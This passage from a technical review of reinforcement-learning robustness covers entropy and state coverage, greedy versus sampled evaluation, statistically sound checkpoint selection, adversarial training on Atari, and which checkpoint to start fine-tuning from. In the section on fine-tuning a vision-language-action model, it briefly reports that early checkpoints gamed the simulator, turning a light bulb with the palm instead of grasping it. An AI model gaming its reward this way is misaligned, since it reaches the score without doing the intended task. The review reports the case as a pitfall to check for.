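Ashlag, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, came closest to separating the two. They trained PPO agents to push a puck to a goal, with bonuses for random actions and for moving the puck through varied positions. They then continued training for 2 million steps with only the bonus for varied positions. The agents' actions became much less random, but their return, the variety of positions, and their success rate with an obstacle in the way all held up.

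In this task, taking less random actions late in training did no visible harm as long as coverage stayed wide. The experiment doesn't include the reverse case, in which actions stay random and coverage narrows. Obstacles are also changes in the environment, and varied routes clearly help a policy get around them. It's less clear that variety would help a policy with a noisy sensor. Even for obstacles, the best bonus depended on the layout. In a grid world, the bonus for varied states helped most against a large wall, while the bonus for random actions did slightly better against small scattered obstacles.

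Bono, Madan and colleagues (2024), in *The Indoor-Training Effect*, also explain robustness by the states that agents have explored. They made 60 variants of simplified Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout. In the noisy variants, they added random numbers to the transition probabilities, so the game occasionally jumped to a state normally out of reach. They trained one group of agents with this noise and another without it, then tested both in the noisy game. Each result is an average over 500 agents trained for 1,000 episodes.

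In many variants, agents trained without noise did better in the noisy game than agents trained with noise. The researchers compare this to learning tennis indoors, where a player can master the strokes without wind. The effect also appeared when they changed how the Pac-Man ghosts or the opponent's Pong paddle moved.

To explain this, Bono and colleagues recorded which state-action pairs each group had tried. When the two groups had tried mostly the same pairs, the agents trained without noise did as well or better. In the variants where the agents trained with noise did better, the two groups' experience differed more on average. The paper reports correlations of 0.43 for Pac-Man and 0.26 for Pong between this difference and the advantage of training without noise. By the paper's definitions, these correlations should be negative if its explanation is right, so there may be a sign error.

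These agents saw accurate observations, and only the game's dynamics changed. Most of them stored their action values in a table with a separate entry for each state, so they couldn't forget a state merely because they had stopped visiting it. The researchers tested the agents every 10 episodes, and in Pac-Man both groups' returns in the noisy game rose with training. They also found the indoor-training effect with DQN, where forgetting is possible, but they didn't compare early and late exploration.

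### Sampled or most likely actions?

A checkpoint's measured robustness can depend on how the tester selects actions, even though the network stays the same. The tester can sample actions at random from the policy's probabilities, as in training, or always take the most likely action.

Suppose a perturbation changes the probabilities of two actions from 0.55 and 0.45 to 0.45 and 0.55. An agent that always takes the most likely action switches to the other action, while the behaviour of an agent that samples from the probabilities barely changes. If the probabilities instead go from 0.95 and 0.05 to 0.6 and 0.4, the first agent still takes the same action, but the sampling agent takes the less likely action eight times as often.

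An adversary can exploit a predictable policy more easily. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* gives a small example in which a policy that ignores its input and chooses between two actions at random does well under attack. None of the eight possible deterministic policies does better against the strongest adversary.

Sampling can also create a false trend across checkpoints. In the leaning-robot model with k = 1, observation noise of variance 1 always adds 1 to the average squared lean. When the policy's random actions have variance 3, this noise raises the average from 4 to 5, or by 25%. Once the action variance has shrunk to zero, the same noise raises it from 1 to 2, or by 100%. The later checkpoint seems four times as fragile in relative terms, although its response to observations hasn't changed.

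Testing every checkpoint with its most likely action, or with the same amount of added action noise, avoids this problem. The relevant test for deployment selects actions the same way the deployed agent will.

### Isolating the cause

Entropy, coverage and training time usually change together, so their effects are hard to tell apart. For example, *EEPO* (2025) reports that a language model's entropy collapsed within the first few steps of training on mathematics problems. Its accuracy then continued to improve on the matching test but declined on problems from a different competition. The paper attributes the decline to reduced exploration, but overfitting to the training problems would produce the same pattern. The test also used new problems, not perturbed ones.

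A researcher could separate these effects by taking one checkpoint from before the policy becomes nearly deterministic and continuing its training in four ways.

| Continued training | Randomness of actions | State coverage |
|---|---|---|
| As usual | Falls | Narrows |
| With the action variance held fixed | Stays the same | May narrow |
| With some episodes starting from states visited earlier | Falls | Stays wide |
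| With both changes | Stays the same | Stays wide |

Suppose perturbed return falls with the usual training. If holding the variance fixed prevents the fall but varying the starting states doesn't, the lack of mistakes is the likelier cause. If only varying the starting states prevents it, reduced coverage is the likelier cause. If perturbed return falls in all four cases, reduced exploration isn't the main cause. The researcher would need to repeat the experiment over several independent training runs and test every policy using its most likely action. Because extra randomness can slow learning, the researcher would also need to compare policies with similar clean returns.

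Fixing the variance is a cleaner test than using SAC's entropy target. The target applies to the average over states, so a policy can meet it by acting randomly where mistakes are harmless and predictably where they do serious harm. Eysenbach and Levine saw this in a navigation task, where the agent acted predictably near penalized regions and more randomly after passing them. An agent that does this gets little practice with the most harmful mistakes.

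*Long-MDR* (2026) already uses similar branching to train research agents based on language models. When entropy keeps falling and reward has stopped rising, the method returns to a checkpoint from before the collapse and continues with a stronger entropy bonus. It also lowers the learning rate, so a comparison with the original run would isolate the effect of entropy only if that run's learning rate were lowered too.

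## How long should a policy be trained, and which checkpoint should be kept?

To avoid deploying a fragile policy, practitioners can test its saved checkpoints with perturbed observations and keep the one that does best, even if they don't know why the policy becomes fragile. By repeating these tests over several training runs, they can also learn whether future runs should be shorter.

### A selection procedure

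The first step is to fix a selection rule before seeing the scores. The retention ratio is a poor rule because it can favour policies that have barely learned the task. The return expected in use is better. Suppose one checkpoint has a clean return of 3,000 and a perturbed return of 1,500, while another has 2,700 and 2,400. The second earns more on average if perturbations occur in more than a quarter of episodes. For a robot whose sensor rarely fails, the first is better, unless a failure could cause damage that the reward doesn't include.

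The next step is to save checkpoints at regular intervals and test each one without noise, with the noise expected in use, and with stronger noise. The tests should use the same starting states and noise sequences for every checkpoint, so that none gets an easier test.

Finally, the chosen checkpoint needs a second test alongside the final checkpoint, with new random seeds and an attack that was not used to choose it. Ranking checkpoints by their return under a single attack favours any checkpoint on which that attack happens to fail. An adversary trained against the frozen policy suits this test, because training one for each of 20 checkpoints takes too much compute but training two may be feasible.

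Some language-model researchers already separate checkpoint selection from reporting. *Credit Where It Matters* (2026) chose each method's checkpoint by its success on validation tasks and reported scores on a separate benchmark. The validation tasks did not include deliberate perturbations.

### Why the best score is too high

Suppose 20 checkpoints are equally good and a researcher tests each one for 50 episodes. If return varies between episodes with a standard deviation of 600, each average has a standard error of 600/√50, or about 85. The highest of 20 independent averages will lie about 1.87 standard errors above the true value, so the checkpoint with that average will look about 160 points better than it is.

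If the checkpoints' true returns also differ, part of the winner's lead is real. With normally distributed true returns of standard deviation τ and a standard error of e, the real share of its lead over the average checkpoint is, on average,

$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+e^2}$$

With τ = 85 and 50 episodes per checkpoint, the top-scoring checkpoint appears to lead by about 224 points, and half of that lead is luck. With 200 episodes per checkpoint, the apparent lead shrinks to 177 points, but the real lead grows from about 112 points to 142 because the extra episodes lead to a better choice.

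Testing the winner on new episodes removes the bias from its score. If the winner and the last checkpoint are each tested on 200 new episodes, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 60, which is small enough to confirm a true lead of 160 points.

### How much of the published gains is luck?

Gábrisch and Megyeri appear to have used the same episodes to choose the checkpoints and to report their distances, so the gains they found for undisturbed robots need this correction. They tested each TRPO checkpoint with only 10 random seeds. For Hopper, the checkpoint that ran farthest beat the last one by 346. Luck alone would produce a gain of about that size among 20 equally good checkpoints if the standard deviation of distance between episodes were 590, a fifth of the average distance.

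The variation could easily have been larger. If a robot is equally likely to fall at every step, the standard deviation of its distance roughly equals its average distance. With 10 episodes, the best of 20 equally good checkpoints would then look almost 60% better than it is. The published TRPO gains for Hopper and Walker2d, and even Humanoid's 36% gain with longer training episodes, are all smaller.

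The result for smoothed PPO is much stronger. Its tests stopped at 2,000 steps, so at speeds of up to about 3, no robot could cover a distance of more than about 6,000. Distances between 0 and 6,000 can't have a standard deviation above 3,000, so with 100 seeds the standard error is at most 300 and the bias at most about 560. The gain was 3,063, so most of it must reflect real differences between checkpoints, though those differences could still come from oscillation.

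Picking the best of five checkpoints also explains little of the 937-point drop in the adversarially trained Hopper agent's return under attack late in training. Chance would raise the best checkpoint's score by only about 100 points.

In language models, picking the best checkpoint can also distort comparisons between training methods. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) reports scores for 24 combinations of model and method. Using the best checkpoint for each combination, instead of the checkpoint at a fixed training budget, raised average scores by 1.98 points for existing methods and 1.71 for the new ones. Choosing a separate checkpoint for each benchmark added another 0.52 points, but a user can deploy only one of those checkpoints at a time. Results for several noise levels have the same problem if the best checkpoint is chosen separately for each level.

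*Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* avoids much of this bias by using separate episodes for selection and measurement. The researchers trained PPO 30 times on each of seven control tasks. They compared keeping the last policy with keeping the one that did best in five validation episodes, and measured the true quality of every policy from 500 other starting states. The validated policy beat the last one in about 66% of comparisons and tied it in 8%.

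The researchers also chose policies by their average return over the last 50 training episodes, which requires no extra episodes. This did little better than keeping the last policy, partly because those episodes came from several successive policies, so the average hid any brief peak in performance. Validation beat this method in about 66% of comparisons too.

These results concern clean return. The last policy was usually not far behind the best one. In 20 of 21 combinations of task and training stage, its return was typically more than three quarters of the way from that of the worst policy so far to that of the best. Validation helped most when the last policy had fallen far below the best one, which is partly true by definition.

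### Variation between episodes and between runs

More test episodes make it clearer which policy from a given run is best. They are little help in deciding how long to train the next run, because that run may peak at a different time or not at all.

If R runs each get E test episodes, the standard error of their overall average is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{R}+\frac{\sigma_{\text{episode}}^2}{RE}}$$

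Suppose the standard deviation is 500 between runs and 600 between episodes. With five runs of 50 episodes each, the standard error is 227. Doubling the number of episodes lowers it only to 225, while doubling the number of runs lowers it to 160.

Published error bars often leave out variation between training runs. *Credit Where It Matters*, for example, repeats its benchmark evaluation three times on one fixed checkpoint, so the reported spread doesn't include that variation.

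A researcher could set the training length for future runs by choosing the best stopping time on some runs and testing it on others. If stopping at, say, 60% of training also beats the last policy in the held-out runs, shorter training is justified. If the best stopping time varies between runs, the researcher should train for the full length and select a checkpoint from each run.

### When the real conditions are hard to test

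A simulator can add Gaussian noise at any level, but a new robot or an unfamiliar sensor fault may be harder to reproduce. For changes in physics, Ada and colleagues suggest proxy validation tasks with conditions between those used in training and those expected later. For example, if a robot trained with a torso of 3.5 units will be used with one of 7, its checkpoints could be tested at 5 or 6. They treat the training iteration as a setting to tune, and select from saved policies trained with different settings.

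Their Humanoid results show how a proxy can help. One set of policies, trained with clipping and a decaying learning rate, performed poorly at normal and low gravity but consistently well at 1.5 and 1.75 times normal gravity. Someone choosing policies by training return, or by a test at half normal gravity, would have rejected them, but a test at 1.5 times normal gravity would have shown that they were good candidates for 1.75 times.

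Ada and colleagues also propose that one torso weight can serve as a proxy for others in the same group. But they formed the groups after seeing which policies did well at each weight, so the proposal needs testing on new training runs. A useful proxy for a sensor fault would need to match the fault's structure as well as its size, because a policy that tolerates random noise may not tolerate slow drift.

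Khor and Weng (2025), in *Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer*, take a different approach to choosing among walking policies after training reward has leveled off. Let q(s) be the share of time that a policy spends in state s in the simulator, and ψ(s) the reward there. These shares will be different on the real robot, so the method looks for new shares ρ(s) that give the lowest average reward within a limited shift:

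$$\min_\rho \sum_s \psi(s)\rho(s)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_s\rho(s)=1,\quad 0\le\rho(s)\le1,\quad \sum_s\Big[\frac{\rho(s)^2}{q(s)}-\rho(s)\Big]\le k$$

The number k limits the shift. The last constraint also keeps the Kullback–Leibler divergence of ρ from q below k and makes the problem convex, so a solver can find the global minimum. The method ranks policies by this worst-case average.

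For a small enough k, none of the shares reaches zero or one, and the solution is simply

$$\text{average reward}-\sqrt{k}\times\text{standard deviation of reward}$$

The method therefore favours policies whose reward varies little from state to state. Suppose policy A has an average reward of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.20, and policy B has 0.78 and 0.10. With k = 0.25, their worst-case averages are 0.70 and 0.73, so B ranks higher.

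Khor and Weng claim to prove that this ranking is always at least as reliable as the simulator's own, whatever the value of k. But if the real robot behaves exactly as it does in the simulator, A is better, and only the simulator's ranking is right. They show that an upper limit on the prediction error shrinks and wrongly infer that the error itself does too.

They tested the method on a Unitree G1 humanoid robot, using policies from two training runs. The table shows how well different rankings matched the ranking measured on the real robot, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

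| Real-robot test | Policies | Reward in simulator | Best worst-case estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stepping in place | 13 | Below 0.25 | 0.55 |
| Uneven, slippery floor, full reward | 5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Uneven, slippery floor, stability reward | 5 | −0.3 | 0.9 |

For stepping in place, training reward correlated negatively with the real ranking, and a simulated adversary that pushed the robot predicted that ranking no better than the undisturbed simulator. The estimate's advantage is less certain than it looks, because the best k was known only after the real tests. Even with a fixed k, a correlation as strong as 0.55 among 13 policies would occur by chance about one time in 20.

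The slippery floor changed the robot's physical environment, and neither test deliberately altered the observations. One could apply the method to a noisy sensor by measuring q with simulated noise. However, the method can only reweight states that the simulated robot visited, so the worst case doesn't include a fall if the robot never fell in the simulator.

When real tests take a lot of time or money, ranking checkpoints on recorded data can narrow the choice. *RACE* (Kim, Nah and Lee, 2026) gives each checkpoint the observations recorded in successful trials and compares its actions with the recorded ones. Deviations within the range of actions recorded in similar states don't affect the score. A larger deviation lowers the score for that moment and every later one, because a robot that has gone off course may never reach the later observations.

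The method was tested on eight simulated manipulation tasks, with 12 checkpoints per run. Using held-out demonstrations, it ranked the best checkpoint first in 44% of cases and among the top five in 95%, compared with 31% and 75% for the usual validation loss. It is therefore better suited to shortlisting checkpoints than to choosing the final one. It was meant to predict success with ordinary observations, so anyone concerned about noise would still have to test the shortlisted checkpoints on noisy observations.

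### Selecting policies during training

Checkpoints can also be selected during training. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Bootstrapped Opportunistic Curriculum*, Wu and Vorobeychik (2022) trained DQN agents on Atari games against an adversary whose perturbation budget grew in steps of 1/255. At each stage, they trained up to a set number of copies of the best policy so far and kept only the best result for the next stage.

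In the version that trained on generated attacks, the selection score was clean return plus the average of the attacked returns at the current and previous budgets. The score included clean return because policies with a high clean return were more stable in later stages.

The fairest test of this selection uses RADIAL, a training method that calculates limits on how far a perturbation can change the action values. Both versions below started from the same kind of policy. One trained once per stage, and the other retrained up to three times when clean return fell below a threshold. The attacked return is the lowest return under four gradient-based attacks on the observations.

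| Game (ε) | One run: clean | One run: attacked | Up to three runs: clean | Up to three runs: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway (10/255) | 33.5 | 9.7 | 33.1 | 33.4 |
| Freeway (20/255) | 33.5 | 18.0 | 33.1 | 21.2 |
| BankHeist (10/255) | 1,272 | 60 | 1,226 | 1,224 |
| BankHeist (15/255) | 1,272 | 9 | 1,226 | 229 |

Selecting by clean return worked here because a large drop in clean return often came with a loss of robustness as the policy collapsed. It would not have ruled out the adversarially trained Hopper policy that had a high clean return but did badly under attack. In a fourth game, RoadRunner, training was stable enough that a single run per stage was usually sufficient.

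In one case, Wu and Vorobeychik also found that an intermediate policy clearly beat the last one. When they trained agents on generated attacks with only one run per stage, the policy from the final stage did extremely poorly, so they reported the best earlier one. But each stage used a larger attack budget than the one before, so the stronger adversary may have caused the decline, rather than longer training.

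The main drawback is the amount of computation. Each run used 4.5 million frames, and the version that never skipped a stage needed 66 runs for Pong, or about 300 million frames. Skipping budgets that the policy could already withstand cut this to about 19 runs on average and barely lowered the policy's return. Across the four games, skipping reduced the number of runs by 31% to 71%.

### Which checkpoint should reinforcement learning start from?

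The best checkpoint to deploy may be a bad starting point for more training. Kuramshin, Cloutier and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Finetuning VLAs for Dexterous Manipulation*, using a model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. They first trained the model to control a simulated 16-joint hand by having it imitate a few dozen demonstrations. They then froze it and used reinforcement learning to train a small network to choose the numbers, normally drawn at random, from which the model generates its movements.

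The study compared five ways of adapting the model, with four checkpoints of each, on two tasks. The table gives some of the success rates for pressing a button on a coffee machine. LoRA trains small additions to a network instead of all its parameters.

| Parts trained by imitation | Imitation steps | Success before reinforcement learning | Afterwards, familiar positions | Afterwards, new positions |
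|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movement generator only | 4,000 | 32% | 100% | 94% |
| Movement generator only | 18,000 | 20% | 95% | 90% |
| All parameters | 4,000 | 40% | 97% | 81% |
| All parameters | 14,000 | 80% | 93% | 31% |
| LoRA | 4,000 | 36% | 95% | 83% |
| LoRA | 18,000 | 66% | 55% | 7% |

The model's success before reinforcement learning did not predict its success afterwards. Longer imitation training often made the model harder to improve, especially when the researchers updated the part that processes language. Which parts they trained mattered more than the choice of checkpoint.

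Kuramshin and colleagues advise starting reinforcement learning from the earliest checkpoint that visibly reproduces the demonstrated skill. Checking for the skill matters because some early checkpoints succeeded by exploiting the simulator. When the task was screwing in a light bulb, the checkpoint from 2,000 steps reached 98% success in new positions after reinforcement learning, but it turned the bulb with its palm instead of grasping it. The checkpoint from 16,000 steps had learned a stable grasp but reached only 45%.

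The study ran imitation training only once for each method and did all its tests in simulation. It also tested new object positions, not perturbed observations. Still, it is a good reason to judge a starting checkpoint by a short trial of the next training stage instead of by its current score.

### Stopping early or adding noise later

Stopping early prevents any further learning, whether useful or harmful. In the earlier example with two nearly identical sensors, it would protect the policy from noise, but if the policy was still learning to recover from a stumble, stopping would also cut that learning short. Training with observation noise gives similar protection while the rest of the learning continues.

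Adding noise too early in training can prevent a policy from learning the task. In *Learning Dexterous Manipulation Policies from Experience and Imitation*, Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2016) trained controllers for a simulated five-fingered hand that rotates an object. Learning barely progressed when they varied the starting state from the first iteration, but the controllers became much more robust when they began varying it at iteration 10 of about 15, an approach they called delayed robustification.

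In the tests, the starting state varied by up to 20% of each variable's range. A controller trained without this variation dropped the object in 4 of 20 trials, while one trained with it kept hold of the object. The sample is small, and the controllers were simple linear rules rather than neural networks. The tests also varied the actual starting states of the hand and object, so they didn't involve false observations.

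Waiting probably helped because the algorithm had only five trials per iteration to learn how the hand behaves. Variation in the starting state spread those trials over many situations before the controller could handle any of them. Observation noise during training may have harmed the cart-pole agents for a similar reason. DQN agents recovered from the less frequent attacks introduced near convergence, which also suggests that a policy can adapt after it has learned the task.

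None of these studies directly compares adding observation noise early with adding it late. To do so, a researcher could take one checkpoint that performs the task well and continue training it for the same number of steps with and without noise. Comparing these runs with a third that has noise from the start and the same total number of steps would show whether delaying the noise matters.

### Costs and reasonable choices

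Testing checkpoints can take as much computation as training. Gábrisch and Megyeri's smoothed PPO runs lasted 2 million steps, while testing 20 checkpoints for 100 episodes of up to 2,000 steps each could take 4 million. Each test step takes less computation than a training step because the network isn't updated. *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* keeps validation to about 20% of the computation used for training by testing less often when episodes are long.

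Testing in two rounds also takes fewer steps. If each episode lasts 1,000 steps, testing 20 checkpoints for 50 episodes at each of four noise levels would take 4 million steps. Testing each checkpoint for 10 episodes at the expected noise level, and then running the full test on only the best five, would take 1.2 million.

Keeping the last checkpoint is reasonable when returns barely oscillate or the second test shows no clear difference. Keeping an earlier checkpoint makes sense when it performs better in that test, and this takes little extra work if the checkpoints already exist. Shortening future runs requires evidence from several runs that average perturbed return declines after some point.

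If every checkpoint does badly with the expected noise, choosing among them can't help much, and it is better to continue training with noise added. A penalty on large changes in action is worth trying when the exact form of the noise is unknown. Both methods can lower clean return, so the new checkpoints should go through the same selection.

Adversarial training is worth its drawbacks mainly when someone might tamper with the observations, or when a rare worst case would be very harmful. In BankHeist, an ordinary DQN agent had a clean return of 1,326 but scored 0 under attack at a budget of 15/255. Wu and Vorobeychik's most robust agent had an 8% lower clean return but scored 962 under attack.
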